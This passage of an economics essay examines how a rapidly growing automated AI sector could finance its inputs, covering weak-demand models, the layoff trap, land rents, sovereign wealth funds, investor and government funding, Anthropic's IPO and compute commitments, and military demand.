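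Imas considers investment above 50 per cent unrealistic unless there are many more opportunities to invest profitably. An industrial explosion would provide them. Investment is even higher in Binder's fastest scenario, because new machines quickly earn back their cost. Interest rates would then be high, so a floor near zero would not matter. Imas's trap is more likely at the end of such a boom, when factories have caught up with their orders and owners see little reason to build more.

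### Why Imas thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely

Imas gives several reasons for doubting his own result. The labour share would have to fall a long way, which would probably take time, since people would keep some jobs that need physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. People also keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and video games. AI could create products that even wealthy owners would spend more on, and firms that expected such markets would invest in them. Governments would probably expand social insurance or share out ownership before the economy began to shrink. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably would not reverse it.

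The first reason is weaker than it looks, because in the version without investment a modest fall in the labour share can be enough. The threshold depends on how much cheaper goods raise baseline consumption:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output falls below 100 if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 or more | Never |

With the value of 40 that Imas assumes in his example, output would shrink once the labour share fell from 60 to 57 per cent. His argument therefore depends mostly on new wants and investment.

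Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies more generally to predictions of collapse. He was responding to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI keeps raising output, but that output never reaches ordinary people and the consumer economy fails. Albrecht points out that every dollar of output is someone's income. If the labour share of income fell from 56 to 46 per cent, owners would receive the difference. They would spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment. Falling prices would also encourage people to buy more.

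The accounting is correct, but it applies only to goods that firms make. In Imas's example, output and income fall together from 100 to 52, so they remain equal. Albrecht is more persuasive when he notes that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is how owners' income currently gets back into circulation.

### What central banks could do

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on interest rates. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, and capitalists enjoy holding wealth as well as consuming. AI advances raise capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf set the productivity of capital so that the economy could eventually produce 10 per cent more.

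If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output multiplied by capital's share stays constant, so output falls by 7 per cent, to 40/43 of its original level. If the bank adjusts the rate to maintain full employment, output rises by the full 10 per cent. Workers' consumption drops at first but later exceeds its starting level, because they receive a slightly smaller share of a larger output.

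The fixed-rate formula gives a fall of 58 per cent when applied to Imas's much larger shift, in which capital's share rises from 40 to 95 per cent. A central bank would try to prevent that, but Fornaro and Wolf expect it to face two problems. Early on, automation reduces demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank must tolerate some inflation. Later, when the investment boom fades, workers' low spending may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which would reduce firms' costs while raising workers' incomes.

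### The labour share in 2026

The US labour share is falling but is still far above 5 per cent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau had reported 53.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, also a record low at the time. It has since revised its data, so some of the difference may not be a real fall. Even if the whole difference is real, the labour share would take about 45 years to reach 5 per cent at this pace.

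Workers' purchasing power is still growing. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation and hours worked rose 0.2 per cent, while output rose 2.3 per cent. Output has kept growing despite a record-low labour share, which could easily stop growth in the version of Imas's model without investment. These figures cannot show what would happen if the labour share fell by tens of percentage points within a few years.

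### The layoff trap

If layoffs reduce spending, firms might be expected to hold back for their own sake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why competing firms would not. Their model has N firms that sell to the same customers. Each starts with L jobs at a wage w, and firm i automates a fraction αᵢ of them. Total spending on the firms' products is

D = A + λwL × [N − (1 − η)(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N)]

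Here A is spending that does not depend on these firms' wages, λ is the fraction of those wages that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the fraction of lost pay that workers recover from new jobs or benefits.

Suppose there are ten firms, each worker earns $50,000, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay. When a firm replaces a worker, the worker's income falls by $35,000 and the ten firms together lose $17,500 in sales. If the AI costs $15,000 a year, the firm saves $35,000 but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, $1,750. It will therefore keep automating until fitting AI to the next job costs $33,250. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop when that cost reached $17,500.

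The next table uses the same proportions and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative assumption that each job is harder to automate than the one before. If a firm automated every job, fitting AI to the final one would cost a full year's wage.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Rise in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 25% |
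| 2 | 53% | 4.6% | 37% |
| 10 | 67% | 1.2% | 47% |
| Very many | 70% | Zero | 49% |

When many firms compete, they automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. They gain nothing from it, and workers lose nearly half their income. A promise to automate less would not last, because each firm does better by automating no matter what its rivals do.

The baseline model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the gap narrows but does not close. Total sales could still recover fully. In the ten-firm example, owners who spent half of each $35,000 saving on the firms' products would replace the whole $17,500 that workers stopped spending. Owners in an automated sector would spend far more than half of their savings on machines, so the trap describes robot factories that reinvest their profits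 less well than it describes ordinary firms that adopt AI.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have no data showing the trap at work. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, but acknowledge that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough for a clear test. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

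### When people save too little

Imas's economy shrinks because owners save more than firms will invest. Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs describe the opposite problem, too little saving, in their 2015 paper *Robots Are Us*. Kotlikoff explains it for a general audience in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* In the 2015 model, people work when young, save for retirement and spend everything when old. They leave nothing to their children, so each generation has to pay for the economy's machines out of its wages.

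In a simple model, young people can either write code or say prayers, which stand for all services that only people can provide. If code suddenly lasts longer, demand for programmers is high at first. Wages and savings rise, firms have more machines and output grows. But the old code remains in use, and new programmers have to compete with it, just as a new chess program today has to compete with existing ones. Many programmers go back to praying, wages fall in both occupations, and young people save less. Even with more code than ever, the economy can eventually have so few machines that output falls below its original level.

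Imas reports the results of one simulation in which people save a fifth of what they earn:

| | Change from the start |
|---|---|
| National income, at first | +7.8% |
| National income, in the long run | −4.2% |
| Stock of machines and buildings | −65% |
| Wages | −25% |
| Long-run welfare | −16.5% |

When people save 85 per cent instead, the same improvement in code makes them permanently better off. The result depends on saving, and on old people consuming their wealth instead of passing it on. Kotlikoff defends that assumption by pointing to the debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind. But companies, foundations and states also own capital, and they have no retirement in which to spend it.

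The model's timescale also fits an industrial explosion badly, because each period lasts 30 to 40 years. If the number of machines could double every year, one generation of owners could build far more than they could consume before they died. A shortage of savings is a more realistic danger where automation is slow and machines earn only modest returns. Similarly, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found in related work that small improvements in robots could leave people worse off in the long run, even though large ones helped them. They add that transfers between generations can make sure everyone gains.

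Faster wear can have a similar effect. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), capital wears out faster as automation increases. When automation rises from zero to 0.25 on the model's scale, the cost of replacing capital grows from 11 to 22 per cent of output, consumption falls by 26 per cent, and total output falls by 12 per cent. An automated sector that had to replace its robots every two or three years would likewise have less to sell, regardless of demand.

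### Land and other things machines cannot make

The ten mine owners could also spend their money on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks when automation makes such scarce things more expensive. People in the model buy an automated good that keeps getting cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. They always divide whatever they don't spend on the automated good between land and everything else in the same proportion. It follows that

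total land rent = (β/γ) × (total resources − spending on the automated good)

where β and γ measure how much people value land and everything else. Land rent rises if, and only if, people spend less in total on the automated good.

Suppose people spend a total of 100 on automated goods and land. If they spend 40 on automated goods, land rent is 60. If automated goods become so cheap that people spend only 10 on them, rent rises to 90. If people instead respond to the lower prices by buying so much more that their spending on automated goods rises to 55, rent falls to 45. Cheaper automated goods therefore raise land rent only when the price elasticity of demand for them is below one, as it has been for lighting since about 1900.

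If demand for its output were inelastic, an automated sector that rents land from outsiders would lose revenue as its output grew, while land became more expensive. If its revenue fell from 40 to 10 and the total rent on all land rose from 60 to 90, the most land it could afford to rent would fall from two-thirds of the total to one-ninth. With elastic demand, its revenue would rise and land would get cheaper.

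Song supports the result with simulations, not data, and the model assumes a fixed supply of land. In reality, robots could build taller buildings, drain marshes or mine poorer ores, so the rent on many resources would rise less than the formula implies.

How much land each person gets depends on their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. If the two count equally, someone with 1% of all purchasing power and no land gets only 0.5% of the land. Cheap goods would therefore make tenants more comfortable without giving them better places to live. Landowners would collect the rent, and the robot-manufacturing sector would depend on them to spend it.

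### Transfers and shared ownership

Ford proposes a guaranteed minimum income, funded partly by progressive taxes on robot owners. Imas prefers to give everyone a stake in capital through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that could pay dividends to citizens. He thinks this would discourage investment less than taxing profits would. He argues that people should not be able to sell their stakes, because some would lose them through need, fraud or bad decisions and then have neither wages nor capital.

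Imas's example gives an idea of how large such payments might have to be. With the labour share at 5 per cent and no investment, people who spend as freely as workers would need to receive 57 per cent of all income to keep output at 100, so dividends would have to provide the other 52 per cent. If owners invested 20, dividends of about 24 per cent of income would be enough. If they invested 36.5, no dividends would be needed to maintain demand, though most people would still need them to live on.

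The source of buyers' money matters more to the automated sector's budget than the amount. If a government taxes the sector $5 billion and gives the money to households, who spend it all on the sector's goods, the sector gets its $5 billion back, but it has handed over $5 billion worth of goods and has no more money for its suppliers than before. Dividends that the sector pays to citizens have the same effect. Such payments ensure that people share in what robots make, which is an excellent reason for them, but they do not help the sector buy its inputs.

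Giving buyers money that would otherwise sit idle does help. If the government took the $4.9 billion that the ten mine owners kept in cash and gave it to people who wanted machine-made goods, the sector's shortfall would disappear. A public fund that owned the mines could do the same without a tax, because payments for ore would go straight to people who would spend them. Similarly, Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

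Some of the extra spending would not reach the sector. If people used their dividends to compete for the same houses, landlords would receive the money. Song shows that moving money from one person to another raises the price of land if the recipient spends more of each extra dollar on land than the giver did, regardless of which of them is poorer.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge these policies by whether they would stop firms from automating too much. A universal basic income would raise every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automated, so it would not change any firm's decision to replace workers. Giving workers a share of profits would bring automation closer to the level that is best for firms as a group, but no firm would do this voluntarily. A tax on each automated job, $15,750 in the ten-firm example, would prevent the excess automation. It could also fund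 retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and eventually the tax itself. A basic income would still keep customers solvent, if that is the aim rather than slowing automation.

Governments could also support wages by spending more on work that people do. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the economy's labour share as an average of the shares in private business and in more labour-intensive public services. Suppose wages make up 40 per cent of value added in private business and 80 per cent in public services such as schools and care homes. If public services grew from a fifth to two-fifths of the economy, the overall labour share would rise from 48 to 56 per cent. If automation meanwhile halved the private figure to 20 per cent, the overall share would be 44 per cent, four points below where it started. Teachers and carers would then buy some of the goods that factory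 workers no longer could.

This is harder for a country that does not own the machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that uses foreign AI and pays licence fees for it. In the main version, these fees come to about an eighth of output, and foreigners gradually acquire about 70 per cent of the country's capital. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing mostly miss the fees, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on payments leaving it, can reach them. The model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so it cannot show a slump. It does show that a dividend for American citizens would not give British customers money to spend. For that, the British government would need to collect a share of the fees or own part of the companies that receive them.

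## Paying for inputs with investors' and governments' money

A robot-building sector can pay its suppliers before it has many customers if someone else puts up the money. It can sell shares, which entitle their buyers to part of any future profit and never need repaying. It can borrow, but then it owes fixed payments even if its robots don't sell. A government can order robots that don't exist yet and pay part of the price in advance. Or the owners can use profits from another business, as Alphabet does when it uses advertising income to build data centres.

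Outside money helps the sector pay for inputs only if the sector receives it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), when the company prepared to go public in November 2026, it planned to sell about 801 million new shares while existing shareholders sold 24 million of theirs. Anthropic would get nothing from the existing shareholders' sales. It also gets nothing when investors later trade its shares among themselves, though a high share price lets it raise more the next time it sells new ones.

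Finance suits a temporary need much better than a permanent one. Suppose the sector's $10 billion input bill doubles every year and the sector borrows all of it. Over five years it borrows 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion dollars, or $310 billion in total. Each year lenders must lend more than in all previous years combined. If the sector then no longer needs outside inputs, it has to earn only enough to service the debt, about $31 billion a year at 10 per cent interest. Otherwise it also has to find $320 billion for the next year's inputs.

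### Binder's investor-funded model

The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* opens with a short calculation of how much outsiders would have to invest. They put a fixed fraction of national output into the automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its stock of machines and buildings, K, therefore grows at

dK/dt = gK + sY

Here g is the von Neumann growth rate, Y is the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and s is the fraction of it that outsiders invest. The first term is what the sector builds for itself and the second is what it receives. If the sector starts from nothing, the solution is

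K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the existing economy. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the sector needs capital worth kY. Setting K(t) equal to kY and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if outsiders invest 13 per cent of national output, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 per cent. Using round values of 0.6 a year for g and three for k roughly reproduces both results. The dollar amounts below are for an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States.

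| Fraction invested | Amount a year | Time for total output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | $3.9 trillion | 4.5 years |
| 1% | $300 billion | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | $30 billion | 12.5 years |

The fraction matters so little because the sector builds nearly all of its own capital. At a growth rate of 0.6, its capital grows tenfold in less than four years, so a sector that starts with a tenth of the money is only about four years behind. In the slowest case, outsiders invest $375 billion over 12.5 years, and the sector ends up with $90 trillion of capital.

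Investors could easily provide that much. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Together, the two share sales would cover the slowest case for about five years.

But in the model, the sector also stops needing outsiders. They contribute the same amount each year while the sector grows, so their contribution falls from all of the sector's resources to a tiny fraction of its output. This is reasonable if the first investors are buying machines for a sector that will soon make its own, but not if the sector needs more mechanics, components and mining rights each time it doubles.

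Suppose instead that the sector has to buy $10 of inputs from outside for every $100 of output, at today's prices, and that investors pay for all of them. Its output then cannot exceed s/0.10 times that of the existing economy. If outsiders invest 13 per cent of their output, the limit is 1.3 times the existing economy, enough for total output to double. If they invest 0.1 per cent, the sector stops growing at a hundredth of the size of the existing economy. In Binder's model, investing a smaller fraction only delays growth, but here it also lowers the limit on the sector's size.

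The higher figure is also hard to reach, because it would take everything the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing. A country that spent all of that on robot factories would get no new homes or hospitals, even to replace old ones, until the factories began to supply them. Long before then, competition for savings would probably raise interest rates for other borrowers.

### What a claim on cheap goods is worth

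People invest hoping to spend the returns on something they want. An investor who wants robot-made goods will be happy if they become abundant, but for one who wants a house by the sea, a private tutor or a supply of energy, the value of the investment depends on how much of these the robots' output will buy.

Suppose a sector makes 100 units a year, each worth $1 billion, and spends $10 billion on inputs from outside the sector. Its output then rises tenfold, while the prices of land, energy and human services stay the same. The table values all the sector's output, including the machines it keeps, at the price outsiders pay.

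| | At the start | Price falls by 80% | Price falls by 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price per unit | $1 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| Value of output | $100 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Left after paying for inputs, if each unit needs as much as before | $90 billion | $100 billion | −$50 billion |
| Left after paying for inputs, if each unit needs a tenth as much | $90 billion | $190 billion | $40 billion |

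If output grows tenfold and its price falls by 80 per cent, the output is worth twice as much as at the start. If the price falls by 95 per cent, it is worth half as much. These cases correspond to demand elasticities of about 1.4 and 0.8, if the sector always sells the same fraction of its output and buyers' incomes don't change. Nordhaus's pooled estimate for American consumers was 0.81, so the second case is at least plausible.

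The cost of inputs makes the result worse for investors. If the price falls by 80 per cent and each machine needs as many inputs as before, the sector has $100 billion left after paying its suppliers, compared with $90 billion at the start, even though it builds ten times as many machines. If the price falls by 95 per cent, the sector cannot pay its suppliers, and investors who saw this coming would have stopped putting money in years earlier. Cutting the inputs needed per machine by nine-tenths solves most of the problem in the first case. In the second, the sector can then pay its suppliers, but its owners can still buy less land than at the start.

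Investors who want some of what robots make would do better than these figures suggest. Suppose someone is entitled to 1 per cent of the output, ignoring inputs, and always spends half their money on robot-made goods and half on things like land. In the worse case they can afford ten times as many robot-made goods or half as much land. A standard index takes the square root of the product of these two changes, giving a 2.2-fold rise in purchasing power. So a collapse in prices makes the investment pointless for people who already have all the robot-made goods they want, but not necessarily for others. The very rich, who own most shares, are likely to reach that point first.

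An individual investor can avoid the problem by selling their shares to someone more optimistic and buying land with the proceeds, but investors as a group cannot, because somebody has to hold the shares. Together they can receive at most what the sector earns from outsiders after paying for its inputs, plus whatever robots and other products they want for themselves.

Investors sometimes pay for things that never earn back their cost. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, AI could support a much larger stock of capital, but the economy would never build it if shares were priced correctly. It can build it if investors are too optimistic about returns. Share prices then rise and construction speeds up, while interest rates climb. If firms install enough capital before investors learn their mistake, the economy settles at the larger stock,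 with lower long-run interest rates and higher wages. If investors learn too soon, the boom fails. Either way, the people who financed the boom bear the fall in share prices.

Investors paid for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, and the lines stayed in use even though railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. An automated sector might similarly get its first factories from investors who lose money on them. It could not rely on this for long if it still had suppliers to pay, because a robot factory that can't pay for components has to stop, unlike a bankrupt railway, which still has its track.

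### How companies are paying for the AI build-out

The AI companies already buy computing in expectation of future sales. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this change to $5 billion of short-term computing contracts. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the paper value of convertible notes and other securities, which did not use up cash.

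The company's loss matters less than its commitments to buy or lease computing and other infrastructure, which it put at $895.4 billion in its November filing. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The remaining payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by about 70 per cent just to equal them.

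Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's growth so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose by 382 per cent in the year to the third quarter, but revenue rose by 1,127 per cent, so these costs fell by about three-fifths relative to revenue. A growing sector needs such a fall, though Anthropic's came from rapid sales growth rather than lower spending.

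With the proceeds of its share sale, Anthropic has roughly $210 billion. That would cover its commitments until about the end of 2028 if it earned nothing and had no other costs. Investors have therefore given it about two years in which it can pay for computing even if it has too few customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this arrangement is weak because the company has to pay for its computing whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time.

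OpenAI runs at a loss and relies on investors to cover the difference, while the companies that own the data centres use both their own profits and other people's money. In July 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies' own cash flow | $1.4 trillion |
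| Private credit funds | $0.8 trillion |
| Other borrowing and outside investors | $0.7 trillion |

The forecast is well over a year old, and the actual split may differ. But on these figures, nearly half of the money comes from customers who already buy advertising, software and cloud computing. An industry funded by profitable parent companies can run at a loss for longer than one that depends on lenders, who want interest on time. However, the parent companies' cash flow will not double every year, so if spending on the build-out did, it would soon depend mainly on borrowing and new shares.

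An automated sector that included the AI company, the data centres and the chip factories would need outside finance only for what it bought from others, such as land, specialised equipment and human labour. The AI build-out is good evidence that investors will advance hundreds of billions of dollars to an industry they believe in, but much weaker evidence that they would advance trillions after prices had started to collapse.

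### Why military demand might last

A defence ministry can benefit from the same fall in prices that hurts investors. If output rises tenfold and the price drops by 95 per cent, the investors' total output is worth half as much, but a government that buys all of it gets ten times as many drones for half the money. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon while needing fewer and fewer soldiers. Forethought warns that the leading country could gain a decisive advantage, which also gives every government a reason to pay for factories before they are profitable.

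Military demand is hard to satisfy because a country's safety depends on what its rivals have, whereas a household's need for washing machines doesn't depend on how many the neighbours own. If two countries each own 1,000 drones and one builds another 1,000, the other may want 1,000 more to restore the balance. Both would then own twice as many drones without being any safer.

Yet governments' demand for some weapons has reached a limit. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, because a few hundred can destroy a country and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals. Demand for conventional weapons is less likely to reach such a limit, since armies at war use up shells and lose drones to enemy fire. But treaties could limit these weapons too, and a state that had defeated or far outgrown its rivals would have less reason to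 keep buying.

However much a government wants weapons, it can spend only what it has budgeted. If a parliament votes a fixed sum for drones, the price elasticity of demand is one. When drones cost half as much, the ministry buys twice as many and the makers receive the same amount. The budget would have to double every year for revenue from military sales to keep up with an input bill that doubles every year.

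Defence budgets are also small compared with civilian markets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, about 2.5 per cent of world output. Households worldwide spend more than 20 times as much. Much of this military spending goes on pay, fuel and maintenance. The Pentagon's budget request for 2025 included about $170 billion for buying equipment, a fifth of the total. American households spend about 35 times as much on goods as the Pentagon requested for equipment.

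The table shows how many times a $10 billion input bill could double before it used up each source of money, if the sector captured the whole source and needed no fewer inputs per unit.

| Source of money | Amount a year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| US military equipment purchases | $170 billion | 4.1 |
| World military spending | $2.7 trillion | 8.1 |
| US household spending on goods | $6 trillion | 9.2 |
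| US military spending at its share of output in the Second World War | $12 trillion | 10.2 |

Peacetime purchases of equipment would pay for about four years of annual doubling. A government on a war footing could pay for ten, because military spending reached about 40 per cent of US output during the Second World War. The extra six years could be decisive, since by the end of them the sector might be making nearly everything it needs. But these figures also assume that the sector can deliver enough weapons to earn the money, and every weapon uses steel and machine time that could have gone into another factory. A government that expects a war in five years would therefore do better to pay for factories now and weapons later.

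Someone outside the sector has to pay for these orders, since taxing the sector to buy its own robots brings in no outside money. But the US government raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and this revenue would shrink if automation reduced wages. The government could instead tax landowners and shareholders more, borrow from them, or create money and let inflation reduce what everyone else can buy. Each option shifts purchasing power from outsiders to the sector's suppliers, and outsiders may resist, especially if they see no threat that justifies it.

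### Directing inputs without sales

A state can also provide the sector with inputs without buying its output. It might own the mines, give away building land or require people and firms to work on its projects. The US government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, so it could provide sites and many mining rights for free. Outsiders would still lose whatever else they could have done with these resources, but the sector wouldn't have to sell anything to get them, so the elasticity of demand for robots would no longer matter.

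The United States did some of this in the Second World War. In early 1942 the government stopped carmakers from producing civilian cars, and they switched to tanks and aircraft engines. It later divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among military programmes, which passed their allotments on to contractors. Buying these metals required an allotment as well as money, so civilian firms could not simply outbid the contractors. The government also built factories and leased them to private companies, so the companies did not have to find customers for the factories after the war.

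Firms and workers were still paid in that system. Goods were scarce and the government sold war bonds, so people saved an unusually large part of their income instead of competing for steel and food. Rationing and compulsory saving could supply an automated sector with inputs in the same way, without the need for willing investors. Soviet planners went further and allotted materials to heavy industry for decades, regardless of what consumers wanted.

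Democracies have accepted such controls mainly in wartime, and governments would find them harder to justify for a build-out that threatened voters' jobs. That restraint could weaken if states no longer needed their citizens, which is Binder's concern. He compares such states to oil-rich ones, whose rulers can already ignore their people because they live on oil revenue instead of taxes. During the transition, the state would still need people for the inputs that machines could not supply, which would give people some bargaining power. They would lose that power as the need for those inputs fell.

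A government also cannot order foreign firms to supply its factories. China could direct its own steel and electricity to robot factories, but German and Japanese firms make most of the precision ball screws those factories need. China would have to pay for the screws with something foreigners wanted, or learn to make them itself.
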